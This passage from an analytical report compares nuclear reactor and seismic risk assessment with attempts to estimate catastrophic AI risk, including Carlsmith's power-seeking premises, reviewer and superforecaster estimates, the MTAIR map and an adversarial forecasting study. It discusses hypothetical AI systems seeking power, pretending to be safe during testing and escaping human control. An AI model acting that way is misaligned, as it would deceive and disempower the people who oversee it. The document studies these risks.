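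The team had also fitted almost all its data to one type of probability curve, the log-normal, even where the fit looked poor, but the reviewers thought this was unlikely to shift an estimate by more than a factor of two or three. They worried more about extrapolating from the two reactors studied to 100. The boiling-water reactor in the study had an automatic pump trip that made one type of core melt ten times less likely, and many other reactors lacked it. The reviewers also doubted the team's claim that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added almost nothing to the total risk.

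The reviewers did not object to the use of opinion as such. They compared experienced engineers to the handicappers and bettors at a racecourse, whose odds match the results well over many races. Rasmussen's team had used judgement to estimate single steps, mostly of a familiar kind, rather than to guess the overall probability of a core melt. The reviewers advised extra caution about events nobody had experienced, such as the rupture of the steel vessel that holds the core.

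The reviewers disagreed about whether the analysis was complete enough. The team had argued that it was unlikely to have missed an accident that would change the total risk much. The reviewers replied that no one can prove a tree complete, and that analysts can only aim to show that the omissions are small. They counted an omission as large if it would at least double the total risk. Some of them noted that no one had found a new accident sequence of this size since 1975, and that reactors had by then run for several hundred reactor-years with few warning signs of unforeseen accidents. Another reviewer, the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could analyse so complex a machine well enough to be confident that the probability of a core melt was far below what experience alone could show.

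The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the electricity industry, had also reviewed the study. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argued that the figures were probably too high, and at most four times too low. The industry's reviewers, Lewis's majority and von Hippel all read the same trees and agreed on most of the technical flaws, but drew different conclusions about the total risk.

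### The NRC's response and Three Mile Island

In January 1979 the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement accepting the review's findings. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable. The press reported this as a repudiation, but in the same statement the NRC supported wider use of probabilistic assessment. Its instructions to staff allowed them to use the study to compare designs or rank accidents by importance, provided they took the criticisms into account. Staff could not make the study's probabilities the main basis of a regulatory decision. Hendrie also told Congress that the NRC would review how far its past decisions had relied on the study's numbers.

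Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape, while the control panel indicated that it was closed. The operators misread the situation and shut off pumps that the core needed. The accident combined a small loss of coolant with human error, both of which Rasmussen's team had identified as major sources of risk. The containment building held in most of the radioactivity, as the team had predicted for such an accident. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, from the American Nuclear Society, describes the accident as the event that restored the study's credibility.

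The accident supported the team's ranking of dangers more than its numbers. The trees did not include the actual sequence, in which operators misread an instrument and turned off the pumps. The plant also had a different design from the two in the study. If comparable reactors had run for 500 reactor-years by then, the chance of at least one core melt would have been 2.5% at the team's estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, and about 12% at 1 in 4,000, the top of its stated range. A single accident therefore favours the higher rate by almost five to one, which is some evidence that the estimate was too low but far from proof.

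The reviewers had complained that the NRC's research neglected small leaks and human error. After the accident, the NRC funded studies of human reliability, fires and earthquakes. It was slower to change its rules. Rasmussen's team had also identified the loss of all electrical power as an important danger, but the NRC did not issue a rule on it until 1988.

Companies also learned to use risk models to argue their case. In 1981 the industry began its own research programme on severe accidents, hoping to prevent new rules, and by 1984 it had concluded that the risks were much smaller than earlier studies had found. A company that wants to show a rule is unnecessary can build a risk model as easily as a regulator can. This is one reason the reviewers of the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, who had called it "inscrutable", cared so much about whether outsiders could follow the calculations. In 1990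 the NRC published a new assessment of five plants, with 15 more years of data. Bartel reports that its results were similar to those of the 1975 study but indicated that the plants were somewhat safer.

In a 1995 policy statement, the NRC said it would use these assessments in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data allowed, to complement its existing "deterministic" requirements. Under those requirements, a designer must show that the plant can withstand a fixed list of accidents, whatever their exact probabilities. The NRC also kept its policy of defence in depth, which means having several layers of protection in case one fails. In 1998 it issued guidance on using risk assessments to decide on changes to a plant's licence. A company could therefore use a risk model to argue that a particular requirement did little for safety, but a low overall probability of an accident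 did not exempt it from the deterministic requirements.

### Two answers for the same earthquakes

An earthquake is an extreme example of a common cause of failure, because it shakes every pump, pipe and cable in a plant at once. To include earthquakes in a risk model, an analyst needs a hazard curve, which gives the yearly probability that shaking at a site will exceed a given level. Strong earthquakes are rare in the eastern United States, and geologists disagreed about why they happen where they do. An earthquake badly damaged Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886, and in the early 1980s government geologists warned that they could not rule out a similar one elsewhere along the eastern seaboard.

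Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the NRC, and EPRI, working for the plants' owners, each estimated the earthquake hazard at the region's nuclear plants. Both relied on experts to judge where earthquakes could start, how often they would occur and how strongly the ground would shake at a distance. For many of the same sites, Livermore's mean hazard estimate was much higher than EPRI's, though the medians were closer.

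The difference between the mean and the median pointed to the cause. Suppose five experts estimate the yearly probability of dangerous shaking at a site. Four give 1, 2, 3 and 4 in 100,000, and the fifth gives 100 in 100,000. The median is 3 in 100,000, but the mean is 22 in 100,000, and more than nine-tenths of that mean comes from the fifth expert's estimate. Without it, the mean would be 2.5 in 100,000.

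Something similar had happened at Livermore. When analysts reran the calculations with different inputs, they found that one of the laboratory's five ground-motion experts had supplied a model that predicted much stronger shaking than the others, and that this model dominated the mean at many sites. The way the laboratory had asked about earthquake frequency also produced very wide ranges, whose upper ends raised the mean further. EPRI had organised its earth scientists into teams that discussed the evidence together, and had used a narrower set of ground-motion models. In the early 1990s Livermore questioned its experts again, taking more care over how they expressed their uncertainty. Its revised estimates, which the NRC published in 1994, were lower and closer to EPRI's.

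This showed that much of the gap came from how each group collected and combined opinions, and that neither group had a good way to decide how much influence an unusual opinion should have. It did not prove that the fifth expert was wrong.

### A procedure for representing disagreement

The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI then sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee to recommend a common procedure. Robert Budnitz, who had served on the Lewis group, chaired it. In its 1997 report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, the committee concluded that the main pitfalls in seismic hazard studies were procedural rather than technical.

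The committee did not ask experts to agree on the right answer. It distinguished four things that people might mean by consensus:

- All the experts believe the same model or value.
- All of them hold the same probability distribution, and so are uncertain in the same way.
- They hold different views but agree that a combined distribution represents the group fairly.
- They agree that a combined distribution represents the views of the wider scientific community.

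A study needs only the last of these. Its result should show what the informed community would think if all its members had studied the evidence, including how far they would differ. Someone who thinks the hazard is ten times the median can accept such a distribution without changing their mind, provided it gives their view fair weight.

The committee separated roles that earlier studies had mixed. A proponent argues for a particular model. An evaluator weighs all the models, including any she has proposed. A resource expert supplies data without judging between models. An integrator, who may be one person or a small team, runs the process and takes responsibility for the final distribution. For the most disputed and important questions, the integrator brings together a panel of evaluators, has them challenge one another's reasoning and combines their judgements. Simpler questions need less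 effort, so the committee defined four levels of study. It also wanted peer reviewers to follow each study as it progressed, so that they could correct the process in time.

In the example, the integrator would ask the fifth expert to defend his estimate to the others. He might discover that he had misunderstood the question, or he might persuade them. If neither happened but his case was still defensible, the integrator could keep his estimate and weight it to reflect its support in the wider community. Reducing the weight from 20% to 5% would lower the mean from 22 to about 7 in 100,000. The mean would still be more than twice the median, because even a small chance of a very high hazard raises it a lot.

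The procedure gives the integrator considerable power, and two integrators could weight the same arguments differently. Peer review limits this but cannot remove it. The procedure also assumes that people can roughly agree on who belongs to the informed community.

### What carries over to AI

The seismic case applies most directly to AI, because AI researchers' estimates are skewed in the same way. In the 2023 survey, the mean probability of catastrophe was more than three times the median. Anyone comparing two expert panels should therefore check that the analysts combined the answers in the same way before attributing any difference to disagreement about AI.

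The NRC's 1979 rule could also apply to AI. A model may show which steps matter most even if its estimate of the total risk can't be trusted. Rasmussen's team, for example, identified small leaks as a major danger before one destroyed a reactor. But a ranking is only as good as the list of accidents it is based on. Reactor engineers could draw up their list by working backwards from one event, because a large release required melted fuel and they knew the physics of how fuel melts. There is no known event that every AI catastrophe would have to involve. Jackson and colleagues point out that the classical methods assume analysts can specify most failures in advance, while general-purpose AI systems operate in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide their own errors. Von Hippel's doubt about reactors is therefore much harder to answer for AI.

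AI analysts also lack the equivalent of failure rates for valves. Rasmussen's team could borrow data from other industries, and a pump of the same design behaves much the same from year to year. An AI developer may replace its system within months, and nobody knows how well a failure rate measured on the old system applies to the new one. AI failures can also have a common cause, because all copies of a system share the same learned parameters. A developer who uses one copy to check another may be in the same position as the plant whose two pumps had the same careless crew. Multiplying the copies' failure rates as if they were independent, the mistake made in 1965, could underestimate the chance that both fail together.

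Even with good data, the NRC did not let safety depend on the calculated probability alone. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine probabilistic assessment with fixed requirements. They want the same for AI, but warn that developers cannot yet give firm guarantees about systems whose inner workings they don't understand. A nuclear regulator who distrusts a probability can still require a containment building, but it is less clear what an AI regulator could require that would work even if the probability was wrong.

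Finally, the NRC had legal authority over the plants and could inspect them, pay for experiments and order changes. Lewis's review group, which reported in 1978, spent a year on a single study with full cooperation from the regulator, the industry and its critics, and still found parts of it very hard to follow. Recent laws and codes in the EU and California call on AI developers to assess severe risks but mostly let them choose the method. An outside reviewer who sees only a developer's summary has less to work with than Lewis's group, which found that the summary was the most misleading part of the study it reviewed.

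## What happens when the argument for AI catastrophe is written as a model?

Lewis's group could criticise the Reactor Safety Study number by number because Rasmussen's team had written the numbers down. People who worried about AI had rarely written down theirs. They argued in books and essays that advanced AI might escape human control, and a sceptic could reject the conclusion without saying which part of the argument was wrong. In the early 2020s two projects wrote the argument as a model. Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, set it out as a chain of six premises and gave each a probability. A team called Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) set it out as a map of questions whose answers affect one another.

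### Carlsmith's chain

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines one route to catastrophe, in which AI systems take power from humans because power would help them reach their goals. Control over computers, factories or people might be useful to AI systems with very different objectives, just as money is useful to people with very different plans. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence.

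Carlsmith considered only systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, hacking or persuasion, they make plans to reach objectives, and they understand fairly accurately how gaining or losing power would affect those plans. He called them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. Each probability below assumes that the premises above it are true.

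| Premise | What has to be true by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | Developers can build APS systems at a bearable cost | 65% |
| Incentives | People have strong reasons to build them | 80% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to make than flawed ones that still look worth using | 40% |
| High-impact failures | Some systems in use do seek power in this way, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
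| Disempowerment | The problem grows until almost all humans have lost power for good | 40% |
| Catastrophe | This loss drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity | 95% |

The product is 5.1%, which he rounded to 5%.

He gave reasons for each number. He stopped at 80% for Incentives because companies might get the same work done with collections of narrow systems that don't plan as a whole. For Alignment difficulty, he noted that developers select systems for measured behaviour without directly controlling or understanding their objectives. But he expected ordinary testing to expose many bad systems before release, and was unsure how often a system would succeed in pretending to be safe. On Disempowerment, he pointed out that $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far less than the end of human control, but he thought a world that had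 already let AI do that much damage would be in serious trouble.

Carlsmith had limited confidence in his overall estimate. When he entered low and high values for all the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which arguments he had in mind. He also called the estimate a lower bound, because somebody might build a dangerous system out of curiosity without any strong incentive, and he would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

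In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He did not add new figures for the separate premises to the report, so readers cannot tell which ones he changed his mind about. Raising Disempowerment alone from 40% to about 78% would bring the total to 10%. Smaller increases in several premises would have the same effect, but a critic would then have different estimates to dispute.

### Where the reviewers differed

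Twelve invited reviewers gave their own estimates, which ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median just under 3%. The table leaves out one anonymous reviewer whose answers to some premises are hard to interpret. In May 2023 a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, answered the same questions.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Lowest and highest reviewer | Superforecasters combined |
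|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 10% to 90% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 20% to 100% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 0.1% to 90% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 10% to 95% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 0.5% to 95% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 50% to 100% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 0.00002% to over 77% | 1% |

The reviewers' answers vary most on Alignment difficulty and Disempowerment, but the philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest answer to both. Without him, the lowest answers are 15% and 20%, and both ranges are narrower than the one for Timelines.

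Comparing individuals is more informative. The probabilities that the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the premises multiply to 0.5%, while the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's multiply to 44%, about 84 times as high. On a logarithmic scale, the Disempowerment premise accounts for 35% of the gap and the Timelines premise for 25%. Aschenbrenner thought that people could correct a dangerous system fairly easily, with help from other AI systems, good cybersecurity and control over computing power. Kokotajlo expected APS systems much sooner and doubted that governments and companies would respond adequately.

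The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith did to the first three premises, which cover whether powerful AI will come and whether it will be hard to make safe. The product of their probabilities is still lower than his because they gave lower probabilities to the later premises, about what would happen next. Disempowerment accounts for about 65% of the gap between the two products, and the premises just before and after it account for about 30% and 27%. These shares add up to more than 100% because the first three premises narrow the gap.

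However, their combined answers for the six premises multiply to only 0.2%, a fifth of their combined overall estimate. Part of the difference may come from combining forecasters who are consistently high or low. If one forecaster gives each of two steps 90% and another gives each 10%, the average for each step is 50%, and those averages multiply to 25%. But the average of the two forecasters' own products is 41%.

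The superforecasters' answer also depended on the deadline and conditions. In a separate survey question, they gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200 if artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most tasks) arrived by 2070.

Carlsmith's own numbers may have influenced the reviewers. Four of the twelve gave Incentives the same 80% he did, and Aschenbrenner repeated three of his six figures. They may have agreed with him, or had no particular reason to choose different numbers. Rohin Shah tried to avoid this problem by filling in the premises without looking at Carlsmith's answers. He reported in the Alignment Newsletter that this gave 3%, which he revised to about 4% because he thought he had set High-impact failures too low. This makes Carlsmith's influence less of a concern for Shah's estimate, but it is little evidence about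 the others.

### What lay behind the numbers

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the highest estimate. His exchange with Carlsmith, published as *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, is an example of a dispute over Disempowerment. Soares doubted that there would be many "warning shots", failures bad enough to frighten people but small enough to survive, because he expected AI to go quickly from too weak to do a trillion dollars of damage to strong enough to kill everyone. He also doubted that people would learn from a warning. He predicted that governments would not ban risky research on viruses even though the coronavirus pandemic had cost around $10 trillion.

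Carlsmith found the pandemic example fairly compelling but pointed to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, much smaller disasters that had changed how countries treated nuclear power. He imagined an AI system that crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people before anyone could stop it, and thought this would lead to bans and intense international coordination. Soares agreed that such an event might be enough but didn't expect one, because the AI system's level of danger would have to fall within a very narrow range.

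By the end, the two men's disagreement had shifted from Disempowerment to how wide that range is, which is much easier to investigate, though still hard. Carlsmith also said he was thinking of raising his estimate for Disempowerment, because scenarios with a trillion dollars of damage and scenarios with a complete loss of control might overlap more than he had assumed.

No premise in the chain refers to warning shots, so readers have to take them into account when judging both High-impact failures and Disempowerment. Two people with the same numbers might have treated warning shots differently. Another reviewer, Neel Nanda, suggested adding a separate step for them.

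The chain hides another dispute in the same way. Thorstad's 0.1% for Alignment difficulty accounts for almost half of the gap between his total and Carlsmith's, and his estimate for Disempowerment accounts for a further third. But his main objection was to instrumental convergence, which has no premise of its own. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of that thesis, and that none of the leading defences establishes one. A critic can accept that AI systems will sometimes have bad goals, and that power is often useful, while denying that such systems would generally try to disempower humanity.

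*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) comes closer to isolating this point. It matches its own list of claims to Carlsmith's premises, and one claim is that some capable, misaligned systems will seek power to achieve their goals. Listing this claim separately lets a reader look for evidence about it without also estimating how hard it is to build a safe system.

### The multiple stage fallacy

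Soares also objected to the form of the argument. If someone breaks an event into many steps and tries to look reasonably uncertain about each, the product of the probabilities will be small whatever the event is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded Soares's institute, named this the "multiple stage fallacy". In a well-known example from 2015, the journalist Nate Silver listed six hurdles Donald Trump had to clear to become the Republican presidential candidate, gave him about an even chance at each, and arrived at 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

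If an argument has n steps at 50% each, their product is 1 in 2ⁿ, so six steps give about 1.6% and three give 12.5%. Soares noted that Carlsmith's 5% is close to the geometric mean of these two figures, and suspected that it depended heavily on the number of premises.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives an exact answer, however closely the steps are connected, if each probability correctly assumes that the earlier steps have happened. But people find it hard to imagine fully that they have. Suppose the world's institutions are equally likely to be competent or incompetent. Each of three safeguards fails 20% of the time if they are competent and 80% of the time if they are incompetent. Before anything has happened, each safeguard has a 50% chance of failing, and someone who multiplies those figures gets 12.5%. But the first failure is evidence of incompetence, so the second safeguard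 then has a 68% chance of failing, and the third has a 76% chance if both others have failed. The correct figure is 26%, more than twice as high.

Soares thought that probabilities late in a chain should often be extreme. If events have already followed several steps of a forecast, the forecaster probably understood something about what was driving them. People may also avoid very high probabilities out of caution, and a long list of steps gives them more chances to do so. Multiplying the probabilities also leaves out any route to the outcome in which one of the premises is false.

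Carlsmith had anticipated these problems. In an appendix to his report, he shortened the argument to three premises with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. He also reversed both versions, so that readers estimated the chance that each condition for catastrophe would fail. The total barely changed, but this is weak evidence because he deliberately kept his answers consistent and was already used to thinking in six steps.

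Soares replied that even with the premises turned around, catastrophe still required every condition to hold. He wanted Carlsmith to also consider a "default-failure" argument, in which survival is the outcome that requires every condition to hold. For example, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research community. Someone who gave these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would put the chance of survival at 22.5%.

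In his replies, Carlsmith said that this result depended mostly on whether survival required all three. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, for instance. He thought that some claims do contain many separate conditions. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, it is right to multiply the probabilities. A good model should have as many steps as the claim has, and should treat any common cause as a separate step. In Silver's case, this would have meant asking whether Trump was an unusually effective campaigner. Carlsmith also doubted that routes outside his premises contributed as much as half of the total risk from power-seeking AI. If he is right, including them would less than double the estimate.

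The reviews give a rough idea of how much the argument's form affects the estimate. Soares's quick answers to all six premises came to 69%, compared with 77% for the three-premise version. Kokotajlo's six premises multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. Both six-premise figures are lower, as the objection predicts, although Kokotajlo's overall estimate may also have included scenarios outside the chain. The gap is a factor of 1.1 for Soares and 1.5 for Kokotajlo. The superforecasters' fivefold gap is partly due to how their answers were combined.

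The fallacy may well have lowered some estimates, but it cannot explain most of the spread, because the reviewers all multiplied probabilities for the same six premises and still reached results from 0.00002% to 69%. A better test would randomly assign people to estimate either three premises or six, then compare the two groups' overall probabilities.

### Replacing each number with a distribution

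*Dissolving AI Risk*, a 2022 essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum under the name Froolow, used Carlsmith's chain but replaced the single probability for each step with a distribution. It concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is much lower than the usual estimates suggest, with a smaller chance that we live in one where it is very high.

The effect is easy to reproduce. Suppose someone is unsure whether each of three steps has a 10% or a 90% chance of happening, and considers both equally likely. Her best single estimate for each step is 50%, so the simple product is 12.5%. If the uncertainties are independent, there are eight equally likely combinations:

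| Steps with a 90% chance | Chance of this case | Probability of catastrophe in this case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 8 | 0.1% |
| One | 3 in 8 | 0.9% |
| Two | 3 in 8 | 8.1% |
| All three | 1 in 8 | 72.9% |

In seven cases out of eight, the risk is below 12.5%. The median is only 4.5%, taking the midpoint of the two middle cases.

But the average over all eight cases is still exactly 12.5%. This person should give that figure if asked how likely a catastrophe is, because she doesn't know which case she is in. When the uncertainties are independent, replacing the averages with distributions around them shows how the overall probability is made up but cannot change it. Summaries such as the median and the geometric mean of the odds will be lower, and here the geometric mean gives about 3%. Lewis's reviewers had objected to the same kind of choice when Rasmussen's team took the geometric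 mean of two bounds for the failure of the control rods.

The essay borrowed its method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no signs of other civilisations. People who multiply single best guesses for how often planets form, life begins and so on can expect many other civilisations in the galaxy, but sampling each factor from a range can leave a large chance that there are none. Each draw in that problem gives a number of civilisations, so it makes sense to ask how often the number falls below one, whereas each draw in the AI chain gives a probability of catastrophe. Those probabilities have to be averaged to find how likely a catastrophe is.

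The distribution can still affect what people should do. Research cannot reveal that we are safe if the risk is 12.5% in every possible world. But if the risk is very low in some worlds and 73% in the others, finding out which kind we live in could be very useful, because it would show whether drastic measures were necessary.

The meaning of a probability of a probability is less clear here, because the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe is itself a degree of belief. In his exchange with Soares, Carlsmith said he disliked assigning subjective probabilities to subjective probabilities, and suggested that such a statement might instead predict where someone's estimate would end up after more thought. If so, the table describes how a person expects to change her mind, and some of the low-risk "worlds" are only opinions she might come to hold.

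Estimates for different premises may also be correlated. Ten reviewers gave probabilities for all six of Carlsmith's premises, counting Soares's quick answers. Multiplying each reviewer's six probabilities together gives products that average 17%. A simulation that picked a reviewer at random for each premise separately would average only 7.6%, because a reviewer's answers tend to be correlated, and separate draws would often combine one person's pessimism about alignment with another's optimism about disempowerment. Carlsmith had tried sampling from ranges himself and noted that this failed to capture some correlations.

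### MTAIR's map of the debate

Jackson and colleagues observe that people who debate catastrophic AI risk disagree about the structure of the scenarios as well as the values of the parameters. Carlsmith's reviewers could enter any probability but could not add a step for warning shots or connect two premises to a common cause. MTAIR aimed to represent the structure of the debate too.

The project began with a diagram that Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published in 2019. They drew the main hypotheses in arguments about AI risk as boxes, with arrows showing which views led to which. The MTAIR team, led by Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander, added more hypotheses and newer research and rebuilt the diagram in a program called Analytica. The program stores each question as a node, groups related nodes into modules, and can run a Monte Carlo simulation once someone supplies the probabilities.

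Two people could use the map to discuss a sudden loss of control. They would start with the module on analogies and general beliefs about intelligence, which covers questions such as how much human evolution can tell us about AI. Their answers feed into modules on how and when developers might reach high-level machine intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost all the information work people are paid for. They would then debate whether such AI would be "agentive", or act in pursuit of goals, which affects how plausible it is that the AI would try to modify itself or design a successor. They would also consider whether it could succeed, because that partly determines how fast AI would improve afterwards.

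Fast improvement makes it more likely that one system, or a coalition of systems, gains a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. Whether this ends in catastrophe depends on whether the AI is misaligned. In the map, developers could prevent the worst outcome either by giving the system the right goals in advance or by building one that people can correct as they go. If both fail, the path ends at a node for catastrophic misalignment. A separate node covers a gradual loss of control in which no system ever gains a decisive advantage.

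Soares and Carlsmith could have placed their disagreement about warning shots on a map like this. Faster improvement leaves less time for a survivable accident and makes an uncorrected system more dangerous. A network can show both effects as two arrows from the same node, whereas with a chain each person has to work them out in their head.

The team explained, however, that an arrow means only that information about one node should change a person's estimate of another. It may or may not represent a cause. This is enough to calculate what someone should believe, but not what would happen if a government slowed AI development, because the same kind of arrow can represent either a sign of danger or a cause of it. The team also wanted to compare ways of reducing the risk, so it would have needed to establish which arrows were causal.

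*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), the team's summary report, presents the finished map and an initial software version that can accept probabilities. The team had originally planned to have experts supply values so that the model could calculate when transformative AI might arrive, how likely each kind of catastrophe was, and how much a given line of safety research would help. People dispute these quantities most, and the project never elicited them from a panel of experts.

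Instead, the team collected opinions mainly about the model's structure. *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, the introduction to its series of online posts, described the model as preliminary and treated readers' comments as a form of expert elicitation. In the eighth post, *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, the team was still asking what would be useful and how to proceed.

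The numbers were harder to get. Carlsmith needed six probabilities, which a busy reviewer could supply in an afternoon. A network of this size needs far more, and few people are experts on hardware, neuroscience, machine learning and international politics at once. The team could have divided the modules among specialists, but then somebody would have had to check that they all meant the same thing by terms such as "fast". Money and software were also obstacles. The first funding, from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, lasted a year. Editing the full model required an expensive licence, although the free version allowed changes to small parts.

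The map let people check whether an argument they cared about was missing, which is hard to do with a single number. It could also include other people's models. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter in a later thesis on the project, describes how the team put Carlsmith's chain into an Analytica demonstration as the "inside view", an estimate built from the details of the case. The demonstration combined this with "outside view" estimates from more general considerations, giving each a weight. For example, weighting Carlsmith's 5% at 70% and an outside estimate of 1% at 30% would give 3.8%. Someone else could then dispute the weights without revisiting Carlsmith's six premises.

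Adding more to a model does not always make it clearer. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns against combining misaligned AI, harmful use by people, organisational failure and competitive pressure in one risk equation, because they may have different causes and need different safeguards. Yet one of Carlsmith's anonymous reviewers complained that he neglected connections between misuse and misalignment. Modelling each danger separately, with a few shared variables such as the strength of regulation, might address both concerns.

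### Extracting models from texts

MTAIR's researchers built their map by reading the literature and talking to experts, which took a long time. Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, tried to get language models to do this work. His system, AMTAIR, turns a written argument into a Bayesian network. First, a language model picks out the claims and writes them as an indented outline showing which claims influence which. Then it adds probabilities to the outline, and software draws the network.

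His simplest example is about wet grass. In the outline, rain and a sprinkler both affect whether the grass is wet, and rain also affects whether the sprinkler is on. The second stage adds probabilities, such as a 20% chance of rain and a 99% chance that the grass is wet if it rains while the sprinkler is on.

Meyer used Carlsmith's report as a harder test. He says the system extracted the argument successfully and cut weeks of manual work to minutes. But he also calls the extraction imperfect and its validation preliminary, so the test is better evidence that the method is feasible than that it is accurate. To measure accuracy, several people would have to turn the same texts into networks by hand, and a researcher would then compare their steps, arrows and numbers separately with the system's. People would probably disagree with one another too, and their rate of disagreement would show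 how much accuracy one can reasonably expect.

In an example of what can go wrong, the thesis itself introduces Carlsmith's argument with premise probabilities that differ from those in his report. Citing MTAIR's version, the chapter lists them as 80%, 95%, 40%, 65%, 50% and 65% and gives the total as 5%, but they multiply to 6.4%. The first premise also refers to this century instead of 2070. These errors are in the chapter's text and may have nothing to do with the software. A reader who checked only the total would have thought it correct, but comparing her own probabilities with the list step by step would have shown disagreements with Carlsmith that do not exist.

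Carlsmith's argument is also unusually easy to convert into a model, because he numbered his premises and gave each a probability. Most writers use words such as "likely" or "plausible", and a language model's translation of these into 70% or 40% is a guess at what they meant. Such guesses could make two authors appear to disagree when they only write differently. Asking the authors to check the numbers would help, but it would use up some of the time saved.

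Some disputes are not about steps that a model could extract. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks the arguments of public figures into numbered premises and looks for the root disagreements. It identifies two between the investor Marc Andreessen and Yudkowsky. Andreessen thinks that arguments for existential risk from AI make no testable claims and contradict themselves, while Yudkowsky describes a specific sequence in which an AI system escapes and kills everyone. A program could turn Yudkowsky's sequence into a network and assign probabilities to it. Andreessen's objection is that no evidence would support those probabilities, so representing his view as a low probability on one of Yudkowsky's steps would be inaccurate.

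## Do opposed experts converge when their forecasts are laid side by side?

Soares and Carlsmith narrowed their dispute by trading comments on a single premise. In a more ambitious project in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paid eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven who were sceptical of the danger to spend eight weeks finding out why they disagreed. The two groups barely converged. The median sceptic's probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%.

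The project followed a forecasting tournament that the institute ran in 2022. The median AI expert in that tournament gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, and neither group persuaded the other. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had not properly engaged with the arguments for concern, and the new project gave them much more time to consider those arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues reported the results in 2024, and a journal version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

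### Eight weeks of argument

Psychologists call this kind of project an adversarial collaboration. Opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them. The organisers chose both groups because they disagreed, so the medians don't show how common either view is among experts.

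The participants argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which both had to summarise the other's position and look for cruxes. The sceptics had extra reading on AI risk and could question specialists from Google DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

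Participants and organisers produced about 250 ideas for cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 forecasting questions about events up to 2030, and participants spent about ten minutes on each. They spent about an hour on each of four questions, including one on economic growth up to 2070. For every question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if the event happened.

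Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts of catastrophe and none raised them. But three of the six, including one who went from 60% to 30%, attributed the change to how politicians and the public had reacted to AI that spring, just after OpenAI released GPT-4. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. Their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, while their median rose. No comparison group followed the same news without taking part in the debate, so we can't tell how much of the concerned group's five-point fall came from the arguments, though the participants' own explanations suggest that little of it did.

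Little movement is fairly normal for adversarial collaborations. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, questioned 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such projects, mostly in psychology and economics. About 34% said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. No one thought that the results had favoured the other side. These figures probably flatter the method, because they are self-reports and everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a project. (Tetlock also worked on the AI study.)

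The scholars whom Isch and colleagues questioned could test their disagreements by experiment, though, which gave them an advantage over the AI forecasters. Two psychologists who disagree about memory, for example, can design and run an experiment together, and they often discover that each theory holds under different conditions. The AI forecasters could not run an experiment on the end of humanity, so they could only look for earlier events that might serve as evidence and wait for them.

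### Did they understand each other?

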